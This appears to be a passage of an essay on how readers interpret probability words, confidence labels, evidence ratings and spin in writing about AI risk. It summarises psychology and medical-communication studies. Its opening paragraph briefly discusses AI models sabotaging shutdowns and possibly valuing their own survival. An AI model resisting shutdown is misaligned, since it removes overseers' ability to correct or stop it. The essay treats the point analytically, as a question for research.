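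Overstating what is known about causes does a different kind of harm, because the right precaution often depends on the cause. If models sabotage shutdowns because nobody told them which instruction takes priority, developers should rank the instructions and test many wordings. If models value their own survival, ranking might work for a while and then fail when a more capable model has more to lose. A paper that concluded from the present evidence that models have a survival instinct, or that ambiguous instructions are the whole explanation, could send developers looking for the wrong fault.

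## Do readers understand probability and confidence terms as intended?

A carefully worded paper on AI risk can still mislead readers who take "unlikely" to mean something its author didn't intend. Psychologists have tested how thousands of readers interpret probability terms, mostly using sentences from climate and intelligence reports. Readers often misjudge the terms, usually by placing them closer to 50% than their official definitions do. Printing the numbers beside the words helps much more than putting them in a separate table, but readers still often misread the terms.

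Most of these experiments measure only interpretation accuracy. One experiment on AI-written answers also measures reader calibration, meaning whether people end up about as sure as they should be.

### Readings drift towards 50%

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability it was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each probability term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

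| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentence, the median reading of "very unlikely" was the same as that of "unlikely". Readings of the positive terms varied widely, although their medians seem reasonable. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Overall, 53% of best estimates fell outside the official range when the sentence had no numbers, compared with 41% when it had them.

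The figures for the negative terms may slightly understate how well readers understand them. The researchers rewrote four sentences to include more of these terms, and three of the four then contained double negatives, such as one saying it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would not become more frequent. Someone who read two "very unlikely" sentences as 5% but lost track of the negatives in the third and answered 95% would average 35%, close to the median in the table. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, which counts against this explanation.

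A much larger study followed in 2014, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages (summarised in Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

In this study, only 27% of answers from participants in 24 countries matched the IPCC's interpretation of the terms, rising to 40% when participants also saw the numbers. News coverage often included both percentages, but FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* wrongly described them as shares of people. The participants who produced the 27% figure had a link to the official definitions, but they clicked it only about one time in eight.

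Even when the numbers were printed, people's best estimates fell outside the official range 60% of the time. People misread the more extreme terms most often. Printing the numbers raised the share of correct readings from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely", so about two-thirds of answers were still outside the range.

Some participants who read "very likely (greater than 90%)" and answered with a lower figure, such as 80%, may have given their own opinion of the climate claim instead of the authors'. Others were only slightly outside the range, since an answer of 88% counts as a misreading just as 40% does. The format may also have confused people, because ">66%" leaves the upper end of the range unstated. In a later experiment, readings were less drawn towards 50% when the text gave both ends, as in "66–100%".

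### When a misreading reverses a decision

Suppose a security team tells a company that thieves will "very likely" steal one of its AI models unless it buys better protection. The team means a 95% chance. The theft would cost the company $10 million, and the protection costs $8 million and would certainly prevent it.

At 95%, the expected loss from doing nothing is $9.5 million, so a manager who considers only expected cost should buy the protection. A manager who reads "very likely" as 70% calculates an expected loss of $7 million and turns it down. The two managers agree about the evidence, the costs and how to decide, and disagree only about what "very likely" means.

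Buying the protection is worthwhile only if the probability of theft is above 80%, which is the price of the protection divided by the cost of the theft. If the protection cost $2 million, the threshold would be 20% and both managers would buy it. Misreadings are therefore most harmful when the decision is fairly close.

When probabilities are low, the same tendency to read terms as closer to 50% makes people too cautious. Suppose the team calls the theft "very unlikely", meaning 5%. The expected loss is $0.5 million, so even the $2 million protection isn't worth buying. A manager who takes the phrase to mean 33% expects to lose $3.3 million and buys it. Many arguments about AI risk concern improbable disasters, so readers who make this mistake would think those disasters much more likely than the writers do.

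### Where to put the numbers

The American intelligence scale should be easier to read than the IPCC's, because its bands don't overlap and each has explicit upper and lower limits. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested it on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports and estimated what the writers meant by "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four formats.

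| Where readers could find the official numbers | Best estimates within the official band | Average overlap with the official band |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% | 32% |
| In a table behind a link | 64% | 39% |
| In a box that appeared when they pointed at the term | 65% | 40% |
| In brackets after the term | 82% | 66% |

The table and the pop-up box helped little, partly because many people ignored them. Only 47% of those with the link ever opened the table, and they did so for an average of two of the eight statements. Many readers of AI risk reports will probably ignore definitions in an appendix too.

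The overlap score takes the range a reader gives for a term and the official range, and divides the part they share by the total span of both. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official band is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of 19 percentage points, a score of 53%. The measure is harsh, since someone who takes "very likely" to mean 85–90% scores only 33% despite being entirely within the official 80–95%.

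Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data and called the measure "unduly punitive". Their results still support the original conclusion that the agencies' current methods do not get writers and readers to agree on what the terms mean.

Comparing the 82% in this experiment with the 40% in the IPCC study isn't a fair test of the two scales, because the people and topics were different and a wider band is easier to hit. "Very likely" covers 15 percentage points on the American scale and 10 on the IPCC's. Wintle and colleagues also found that some readings erred away from 50%, such as "likely", which people put at 73% on average, above the middle of its 55–80% band. The benefit of brackets appears in both studies, so it is the result most likely to hold for writing on AI risk, although neither study used sentences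 about AI.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared words, numbers and a combination of the two in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement with the official scale than words alone on three measures. The combination did no better than numbers alone, according to the study's preprint, so a writer might drop the words altogether.

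When a writer expresses a probability in both words and numbers, the order may matter. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, people tended to connect the phrase with outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, as they did when they saw only the word, but they didn't when the number came first. It is therefore probably better to put the number first.

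### Fitting the scale to its readers

An organisation could also redefine its terms to match how people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tried this with data from the multi-country climate survey. They used American participants' answers to find the points at which two neighbouring terms fitted a number equally well, and made those points the boundaries. One of the resulting scales was:

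| Term | IPCC | Scale built from readers' usage |
|---|---|---|
| very likely | above 90% | 75–100% |
| likely | above 66% | 40–75% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 15–40% |
| very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% |

They then checked British and Australian participants' readings of the IPCC sentences against this scale and a similar one. Between 41% and 50% of the readings fell within the new bands, compared with 25–27% within the IPCC's.

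Some of this improvement is inevitable because the new bands for the extreme terms are wider. A scale with a single term covering 0–100% would get a perfect score but be useless to readers. The new scale also allows an author to call something "likely" when it has a 45% chance of happening, even though it probably won't happen. "Very likely" could mean 76% or 99%, and that difference matters a great deal if the claim is that a safeguard will work. The way readers usually interpret these terms is a good guide to which ones they will misunderstand, but a scale also has to make the distinctions that a decision requires.

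Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100%, could stand in for each term. The analysts hardly distinguished some terms that the American scale puts in separate bands. On average, the best match was 83.5% for "almost certainly" and 82.9% for "very likely". "Remote chance" came out slightly higher than "very unlikely", at 23% against 19%.

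The researchers built another scale from these ratings and tested it on 27 British analysts. It matched 79% of their judgements, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the one that Britain's Defence Intelligence used at the time. For most terms, the British analysts were closer to the American definitions than to their own organisation's. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the results give little reason to think that working with the terms every day makes people use them as defined.

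### What "unlikely" suggests

A reader can understand roughly what probability a term expresses and still draw a mistaken conclusion from its wording. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight preregistered experiments, with 4,150 participants, that compared negative terms such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small possibility".

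In one experiment, 481 UK residents gave "unlikely" and "a small possibility" similar probabilities, averaging 24% and 19%. But when a scientist in an imagined discussion called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". Participants also chose a value that fitted the phrase from a chart of projected sea-level rises. For "unlikely", 60% chose a value that none of the climate models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". Poor understanding of the chart doesn't explain this, because people who answered every question about it correctly chose extreme values just as often.

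Another experiment put the phrases in newspaper headlines. People thought that more scientists would agree with, and that more solid evidence supported, a forecast of "a small possibility" of a given warming in Australia than one that called it "unlikely". The gap in perceived agreement was large, at 1.17 standard deviations, and the gap in perceived evidence was 0.77. The size of the effect depended on the subject. For a forecast about rainfall in Africa, the first gap was only 0.21 and the second was not statistically significant. The effect was also weaker when a projection went beyond what participants expected.

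The wording of the question may explain part of the effect. When asked how many scientists would agree, some participants may have estimated how many would agree that the warming would happen, rather than how many would agree that it was unlikely. A low estimate would be reasonable under that reading. This ambiguity wouldn't explain the difference in how solid participants thought the evidence was.

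Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive terms, such as "a small possibility", but those aren't neutral either. When participants had to pick a reason to complete a sentence, 97% of those who saw "unlikely" picked a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility". A numerical range of 10–33% also drew attention to the possibility that the event would happen. But people in that experiment were about equally concerned whichever phrase they saw.

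These results matter for AI developers' risk reports, which often use negative terms. For example, Anthropic calls undiscovered misalignment of certain kinds "very unlikely". "There is a small probability that our models have severe misalignment we haven't discovered" could describe the same estimate, but it would probably draw readers' attention to the danger. Writers can therefore reassure or alarm readers by choosing between such phrases, without changing the estimate. Kent noticed in 1964 that "unlikely" could make a grave threat sound too remote.

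Probability words can make it harder to keep inference apart from advocacy. In experiments reported in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), such words conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probabilities, while numbers did the opposite. A reader may therefore take "unlikely" partly as advice not to worry, even if the writer meant only to report an estimate.

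Some writers do mean to persuade. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025), people chose whether to report an estimate in words or numbers. An incentive to persuade made them 25–29 percentage points more likely to choose words, and their readers were persuaded. In one of the two experiments, the writers were academic researchers describing findings to policymakers. Vague wording doesn't prove that a writer is trying to persuade, since they may have no good number to offer. But if someone with a stake in the answer writes only "a serious risk", readers have reason to ask what number they have in mind.

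### Do readers confuse likelihood with confidence?

There is much less direct evidence about confidence terms. The experiments described so far concentrate on likelihood terms, which have official percentages that researchers can use to score readers' answers. Neither ICD 203 nor the IPCC guidance gives a percentage for "moderate confidence", so researchers cannot score interpretations of it in the same way.

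In the survey by Kause and colleagues, IPCC authors seemed to interpret a likelihood term differently depending on the stated confidence. Ordinary readers may well do the same, but a survey of authors can't show that.

The headline experiment provides some evidence that readers also make the opposite mistake, treating a likelihood term as if it were a confidence term. Participants inferred from the wording that one Australian forecast had better evidence behind it than the other, although "unlikely" and "a small possibility" convey about the same likelihood and neither describes the quality of the evidence.

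This confusion could make readers count the same doubt twice. Suppose a writer would give a claim about AI a probability of 85% if the evidence were good, but gives it 70% because the evidence is thin, and adds "low confidence". A reader might see that label and lower the estimate again, to 55%, even though the 70% already accounts for the thin evidence.

A direct test would show people the same 70% claim, labelled either high or low confidence, then ask how probable the claim is and how far one new study could change their minds. Readers who understood the labels would give the same probability under both, but would expect the new study to matter more when confidence was low. Until researchers run more tests of this kind, writers can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by explaining the label, as in "70%, and this already allows for the small number of studies".

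### Can uncertainty wording help people judge AI's answers?

Understanding a term is useful mainly because it helps people decide how far to believe a claim. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured that belief directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 US residents answers to exam and trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare people's confidence with how often the answers were right.

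They measured calibration error and discrimination. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a reader is 90% sure of ten answers and six are correct, the gap is 30 percentage points. If the reader is 50% sure of ten more and five are correct, the gap is zero, so the error over all twenty is 15 points. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect judgement. Both measures are necessary because someone who gives every answer 60% when 60% are correct is perfectly calibrated but can't tell correct answers from wrong ones.

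The researchers extracted the probability that each model gave its own answer, which users don't normally see. These probabilities distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with a discrimination score of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. They were also less well calibrated than the models, mostly because they overestimated how accurate the answers were.

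In a follow-up experiment, the researchers had the models say that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer, and varied the length of the explanation. People were more confident in an answer when the model said it was more sure. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but didn't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. A long AI risk report could gain undeserved credibility in the same way, though the explanations in this experiment were short, with a median of at most 115 words.

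The wording in this experiment didn't depend on the model's internal confidence, so a low-confidence answer could begin with "I am sure". To estimate the effect of accurate wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match that confidence. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination both improved.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation, and no participant used an assistant whose wording was consistently reliable. People might trust the wording more once they had found it reliable, or they might stop noticing it after seeing it many times. The models are also several years old, and the researchers deliberately chose a mix of questions that the models answered correctly only 50–63% of the time.

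Knowing which answers to doubt also didn't help people choose better ones. Participants answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answers, and they were no more accurate in the subset with honest wording. Most lacked the knowledge to correct a mistake. When they rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An official who doubts a claim about AI risk may have better options, such as asking another expert or waiting for a test.

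Honest wording helped in this study because the models' internal confidence was a fairly good guide to whether they were right. Exam questions have known answers, but many claims about AI risk can't be checked for years, if ever. If a writer's confidence is a poor guide to the truth, readers will make the same mistakes as the writer even if they understand that confidence perfectly.

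## Do readers notice labels for fact, opinion and quality of evidence?

Writers can use probability terms to show how sure they are, and other labels to show what kind of claim they are making or how good the evidence for it is. Many people struggle to tell factual claims from opinions, and readers often overlook the word "opinion" at the top of an article. Ratings of evidence seem to have more effect. People trust a health claim less when its evidence is labeled "low quality", but when there is no rating, they tend to assume the evidence is fairly good.

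These findings come from experiments with political statements, news stories and medical research, so applying them to writing about AI risk is an inference.

### Telling fact from opinion

The Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018) describes a survey in which 5,035 American adults were asked to tell five factual statements from five opinions. Pew called a statement factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, so a factual statement could be false. Most people got at least three out of five right in each set, but someone guessing at random would do that well on a given set half the time.

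Party loyalty affected the answers. Among Democrats, 89% correctly classified as factual the statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States, compared with 63% of Republicans. Democrats were more likely to mistake an opinion for a fact when it suited their side. For example, 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans thought the statement that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the health of the economy was factual.

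People who called a statement factual nearly always thought it was accurate. People who mistook a factual statement for an opinion usually disagreed with it. Many seem to have used "fact" to mean something true and "opinion" to mean something they rejected. Readers of AI risk reports might treat claim-type labels the same way, taking "observation" to mean that a claim is certainly true and "judgement" to mean that they can ignore it.

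Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, gave 2,500 Americans the same ten statements and two new ones. One of the two was the false claim that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old. Only 26% recognised it as a factual claim. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the others thought people who believe this are wrong but entitled to their opinion.

Across all 12 statements, 46% of participants did no better than chance. Mettler and Mondak scored accuracy as the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 12, with a minimum of zero. They used a similar score for partisan error, which meant calling one's own party's claims facts and the other party's claims opinions. The averages were 27% for accuracy and 28.5% for partisan error, compared with about 11% on each from guessing. Better-educated and better-informed people made fewer mistakes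 overall, but hardly fewer partisan ones. If the opposing camps in the AI risk debate behave like political parties, expertise may not protect their members from this kind of error.

Some of the partisan gap comes from insincere answers, though. Graham and Yair (2025), in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, compare survey respondents to a diner who loved the food but hated the service. If asked to rate only the food, the diner may still give a lower score because of the service. Similarly, respondents who have no way to say they disagree with a statement may call it an opinion instead.

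Graham and Yair ran four experiments in the United States and Israel, with 10,614 respondents. They asked some people whether a statement was accurate or whether they agreed with it before asking whether it was a fact or an opinion. The extra question narrowed the gap between how political opponents classified the statements, significantly in three of the experiments. They estimate that insincere answers had inflated the gap by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel. But people didn't classify the statements more accurately, because the extra question removed correct answers that people had given for partisan reasons as well as incorrect ones.

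Sorting claims into only two types causes another problem for writing about AI risk. Pew's survey also included a claim that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism. Pew treated it as borderline, and Mettler and Mondak explain that current data can't settle a prediction. Most respondents called it an opinion. Many of the most important claims about AI are also predictions, such as the claim that a safeguard will still work on next year's models. Readers who call such a claim an opinion may treat it as a matter of taste, although evidence can make it much more or less likely to be true. A separate label for inferences would help if readers noticed it.

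Vague words also make it harder to tell fact from opinion. One of the statements Pew classified as factual was that the terrorist group ISIS lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017. Mettler and Mondak kept that classification in their survey but would now call the statement borderline, because "significant" is subjective. The word "often" causes the same problem in "AI models often deceive their users", and a writer can fix it by giving the rate and the test conditions.

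### Labels that readers miss

Peacock, Masullo and Stroud (2022) found in two online experiments that labels showing the type of news story attracted little attention and didn't affect how credible people found the story (*The effect of news labels on perceived credibility*).

Manafy (2019), in *Story labels alone won't restore trust*, gives more detailed figures from a Center for Media Engagement study. The study is probably part of the same research, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Some participants saw a label such as "news", "analysis" or "opinion" above a story, while others saw a label within the story that also explained the term.

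| What readers saw | Correctly recalled the label, or that there was none | Didn't recall whether there was a label |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 25% | 63% |
| Label above the story | 24% | 58% |
| Label with an explanation, within the story | 66% | 24% |

When asked, most people thought the label had been "news", so readers who don't notice the label on an opinion piece may mistake it for reporting.

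The explanatory label was much more memorable than the ordinary one, but the two differed in both position and content, so these figures don't show which difference mattered. The explanatory label also didn't change how much people trusted the story. A well-argued opinion piece can deserve trust, so this isn't necessarily a failure. A better test of a claim-type label would be whether readers later cite an opinion as though it were evidence.

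Readers may also get little practice with such labels. *The Effects of Opinion Labels on News Source Credibility Online*, a dissertation, points out that many search engines and social media sites don't mark opinion pieces as opinion. The Duke Reporters' Lab checked 49 publications and found that labeling on news sites was poor too (*Reporters' Lab study finds poor labeling on news sites*, 2017).

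An epistemic status note at the top of an essay is in the same place as the labels that most people missed. Regular readers of forums such as LessWrong may pay more attention to it, because they expect one and it is usually longer and more personal than a one-word label. A newcomer who follows a link to the essay might not, so a short explanation beside the claim itself is probably safer for such readers.

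### What readers assume when there is no rating

GRADE is the best-known system for rating medical evidence. Reviewers use it to rate the evidence on an outcome, such as deaths or infections, as *high*, *moderate*, *low* or *very low* quality. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies start at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies were badly run, contradict one another, give imprecise results or involved different people or treatments from those in question. They also lower it if they suspect that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. The rating is separate from the size of the effect, so a treatment may appear to halve the risk of a disease on low-quality evidence, and new studies could easily change that estimate.

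A 2020 infographic in *The Lancet* about ways to avoid COVID-19 rated the quality of the evidence for eye protection as low. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, adapted it for two randomised experiments with 2,140 Americans. They varied the rating of the evidence, but every version showed the chance of infection or transmission falling from 16% without eye protection to 5.5% with it.

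In the first experiment, 949 people saw evidence rated either "high" or "low". Those who saw "low" trusted the information less, thought eye protection was less effective and were less inclined to wear it. These answers did not differ significantly between labels that rated the "quality" of the evidence and labels that rated its "certainty".

The second experiment, with 1,191 people, added a group who saw no rating. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

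| Rating shown | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness | Intention to wear eye protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |
| None | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| High | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |

A "low" rating significantly reduced trust and perceived effectiveness compared with no rating, while a "high" rating didn't significantly raise either. This time, intention didn't differ significantly.

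Schneider and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that people without a rating responded to the evidence "as if it was high quality". On trust and effectiveness, the group with no rating was about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high". The 95% confidence interval for the gap in trust between "high" and no rating runs from about zero to 0.42 points, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. The researchers also suggest that people may instead assume middling quality but react more strongly to bad news than to good. Either way, readers gave unrated evidence more credit than the same evidence rated "low".

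Leaving out a rating therefore affects how much readers trust the evidence. If an AI risk report describes a weak experiment without mentioning its weakness, readers will probably trust the experiment too much. Rating only some of the evidence might also make the unrated parts look stronger, although these experiments didn't test that.

Lower trust is the right response to weak evidence, so in this respect the label worked. The experiments can't show whether trust fell by the right amount, because there is no correct score out of seven. Schneider and colleagues point out that health officials may be tempted to hide a low rating so that more people follow their advice. Campaigners on AI risk could face the same temptation. But disclosing a low rating seems to have had a fairly small effect in these experiments. "Low" reduced trust by a quarter of a standard deviation compared with no rating,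 and its effect on people's intentions appeared in only one of the two experiments.

The pattern held in three larger British studies, with 6,489 participants in total. In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) gave people an estimate of the death rate among those testing positive for COVID-19. Labelling the evidence "high" quality again made no significant difference compared with giving no rating, while labelling it "low" quality reduced trust and made people less willing to base decisions on the figure.

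Participants who were told instead that the quality of the evidence was uncertain reacted much as people did to "low" quality. With AI, outsiders often can't judge the evidence because a company has withheld it, and an evaluator who admits this may give readers the impression that the evidence is bad.

Adding a reason for the rating, such as a lack of data or disagreement among experts, didn't change these effects. Giving a reason may therefore do little to change how much most people trust a claim. It could still help an official decide what further evidence to ask for, but the studies didn't measure this.

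### Official terms or plain words

A reader can trust a claim less without understanding what is wrong with the evidence. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) tested understanding more directly. It analysed answers from 995 people in the United States and Norway who had read a summary of a trial on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Each summary described the uncertainty in GRADE's standard language, in plain language or not at all. Participants then said how sure they were about the effect of glasses. The correct answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure".

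| Description of uncertainty | Correct in the United States | Correct in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE language | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Holst and colleagues conclude that plain language helped and that the results for GRADE language were inconclusive, but this doesn't establish that plain language is better. On another question, about whether enough is known to be sure, plain language roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no description (odds ratio 2.05, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 3.57). The odds ratio for GRADE language was 1.34 (0.79 to 2.28). The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. Plain language is still a sensible choice for a general audience, but even with it, most Americans got the first question wrong.

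The table covers people who didn't see a margin of error. When Holst and colleagues added one to the plain-language version, correct answers fell from 37% to 28% in the United States and from 53% to 37% in Norway. More people chose "very unsure", as if they had added the two kinds of doubt together. Nearly three-quarters of those who saw a margin of error misunderstood it. Writers who give both a probability range and a confidence level for a claim about AI could confuse readers in the same way.

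### Conclusions that go beyond the results

Medical researchers use the word *spin* for reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results justify. For example, a paper might play down a disappointing main result and emphasise a subgroup of patients who did well.

Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested how spin affects experts. They chose published abstracts of cancer trials in which the main result was not statistically significant but the conclusion contained spin, and wrote a version of each without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians with experience of running, publishing or reviewing research to read an abstract with or without spin.

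On a scale from 0 to 10, clinicians who read the spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial than those who did not (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the effect might be anything from trivial to substantial. They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article. Perhaps they noticed that something was wrong, but they still rated the treatment more highly.

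Patients and carers may be easier to sway than clinicians. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories* (2019), also led by Boutron, reports that people who read stories with spin rated a treatment's benefit at 7.2 to 7.6 out of 10 on average, while those who read versions without it gave ratings of 4.9 to 5.8. The gaps of 1.7 to 2.3 points are at least twice as large as the clinicians'. But the clinicians read different texts, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

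Researchers have studied how often spin occurs much more than how it affects readers. The systematic review *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* covered 35 reports, and only two of them examined the effect of spin on readers' interpretation.

The clinicians' trial would be easy to adapt to AI risk. Researchers could take abstracts that draw conclusions about a model's intentions from its behaviour alone, and rewrite them to match the evidence levels that Gupta and colleagues propose. They could ask randomly chosen officials how likely the model is to behave that way in ordinary use. A third version could keep the original wording and add an evidence label. Boutron and colleagues compared abstracts with and without spin, so their trial doesn't show whether a label can undo the effect of a misleading sentence beside it.

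### Software that flags rhetoric

AI tools could add labels that writers leave out. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes "rhetoric highlighting", software that would mark emotionally loaded language, buried assumptions, misused statistics and citations that don't support the claim. It would split a text into claims, including implied ones, and retrieve the relevant passages from the cited works. It would then look for known rhetorical tricks and flag the serious ones. Readers could point at a highlight to see a one-line explanation.

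Forethought's sketch describes the tool's design and likely cost but doesn't report a trial with readers. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each, reads 600 sentences. If the software queries a language model five times per sentence and uses 1,000 tokens (small chunks of text) each time, an hour of reading takes 3 million tokens. Forethought estimates that this would have cost at least $1 in late 2025, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars with some models. This is expensive for one person's daily reading but cheap for a report that thousands of people will read.

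False alarms may be a bigger problem than cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of the 600 sentences are misleading, and that the software catches 27 of them but also flags 57 of the 570 sound ones, or one in ten. Only 27 of its 84 flags, or 32%, are correct. Readers might start ignoring the flags or distrusting careful writing.

Measuring such errors requires agreement about what counts as misleading. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* compares GPT models and prompts on reports of cancer trials, and acknowledges that it isn't always easy to tell a balanced account from an attempt to mislead. This kind of test can show how well software detects spin, but not whether readers who see its warnings judge the evidence better.

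The experiments on news labels somewhat support Forethought's one-line explanations, since readers remembered a label far better when it was explained. But these explanations would appear only when a reader pointed at the highlight. Wintle and colleagues found that putting the meanings of probability terms in a pop-up box helped much less than printing them in the text.

Forethought also suggests a version that would warn writers about ambiguous phrasing and unsupported citations before they publish. This looks more promising on present evidence, because readers wouldn't have to notice anything and the clinicians' trial suggests that rewriting an overstated conclusion changes what people take from it. It would work only for writers who wanted to correct the problem, though, and someone set on persuading could use the warnings to find wording that the software doesn't catch.

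## Does naming the cruxes of a disagreement help to resolve it?

Two people can understand every label in a report on AI risk and still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some writers try to make such disagreements easier to settle by stating their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their view. So far, looking for cruxes seems to help people understand why they disagree, but there is little sign that it brings their views closer together.

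### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique called double crux. Suppose you think that middle school students should wear uniforms and a friend doesn't. You look together for a second statement, B, that you also disagree about. Each of you would change your mind about uniforms if you turned out to be wrong about B. In CFAR's example, B is that uniforms reduce class distinctions by making it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another's clothes. Ideally, B is concrete enough to research.

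CFAR advises people to define their terms and list their own cruxes before comparing lists. It then advises them to imagine that someone has settled a crux they share, and to check whether they really would change their minds. Some will find that they had other reasons for their view.

In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien describes the goal as getting both people to agree on the same if-then statements, such as "if uniforms prevent bullying, schools should have them". By this standard, double crux can work perfectly even if nobody knows whether uniforms prevent bullying and both people keep the opinions they started with. According to the chapter's epistemic status note, the technique has had some preliminary success but no formal study.

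Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argues that double cruxes are rare when reasonable people disagree, and that the technique's benefits come from cooperative discussion, which doesn't require looking for cruxes. CFAR's own advice shows why a crux may be hard to find. Someone may have eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough. None of the eight is a crux, because the person would have to lose four before changing their mind. One defender of the technique replied to Lewis that they would value it highly if people could find double cruxes in 40–70% of disagreements. That condition is a good example of a stated crux, but nobody seems to have counted how often people find double cruxes.

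### Adversarial collaboration

Scientists with opposing theories sometimes design a study together and agree in advance what each theory predicts. Psychologists call this adversarial collaboration, and Daniel Kahneman was a prominent supporter.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. "People don't seem to change their minds much," one said. "They just open them a little wider." None of the scholars thought the results had favoured their opponent's theory over their own. Even so, 27 of the 29 would consider joining another adversarial collaboration, and none rated the research as worse than their other work.

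These figures probably overstate the method's success, because everyone who answered came from a project that was finished or nearly finished. Isch and colleagues also relied on respondents' memories instead of measuring their beliefs before and after.

Few people concede defeat, partly because the results often support each side in some circumstances. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) describes two American studies, with 6,181 participants in total, of whether resistance to updating beliefs on evidence is greatest on the political right, greatest at both extremes, or about equal across the spectrum. An earlier version was subtitled "The Answer Depends on the Question".

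Opponents also have to find a test they can all accept, and that test may not be very important. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that such compromises can lead to experiments that test peripheral predictions.

Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, so people who disagree about it have to look for earlier signs. Some people, including Cottier and Shah (2019), have mapped the hypotheses behind disputes over AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked experts to build a similar map from forecasting questions, linked to show how the answer to one should change the probability of another. With these probabilities, people can see which disagreements matter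 most.

### An answer can widen the gap

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause some serious harm, and Bob thinks the chance is 1%. They agree that an earlier event, C, would be a bad sign. Ann gives C a probability of one in three, and Bob gives it 10%.

| | Ann's estimate of the harm | Bob's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| If C happens | 40% | 5.5% | 34.5 points |
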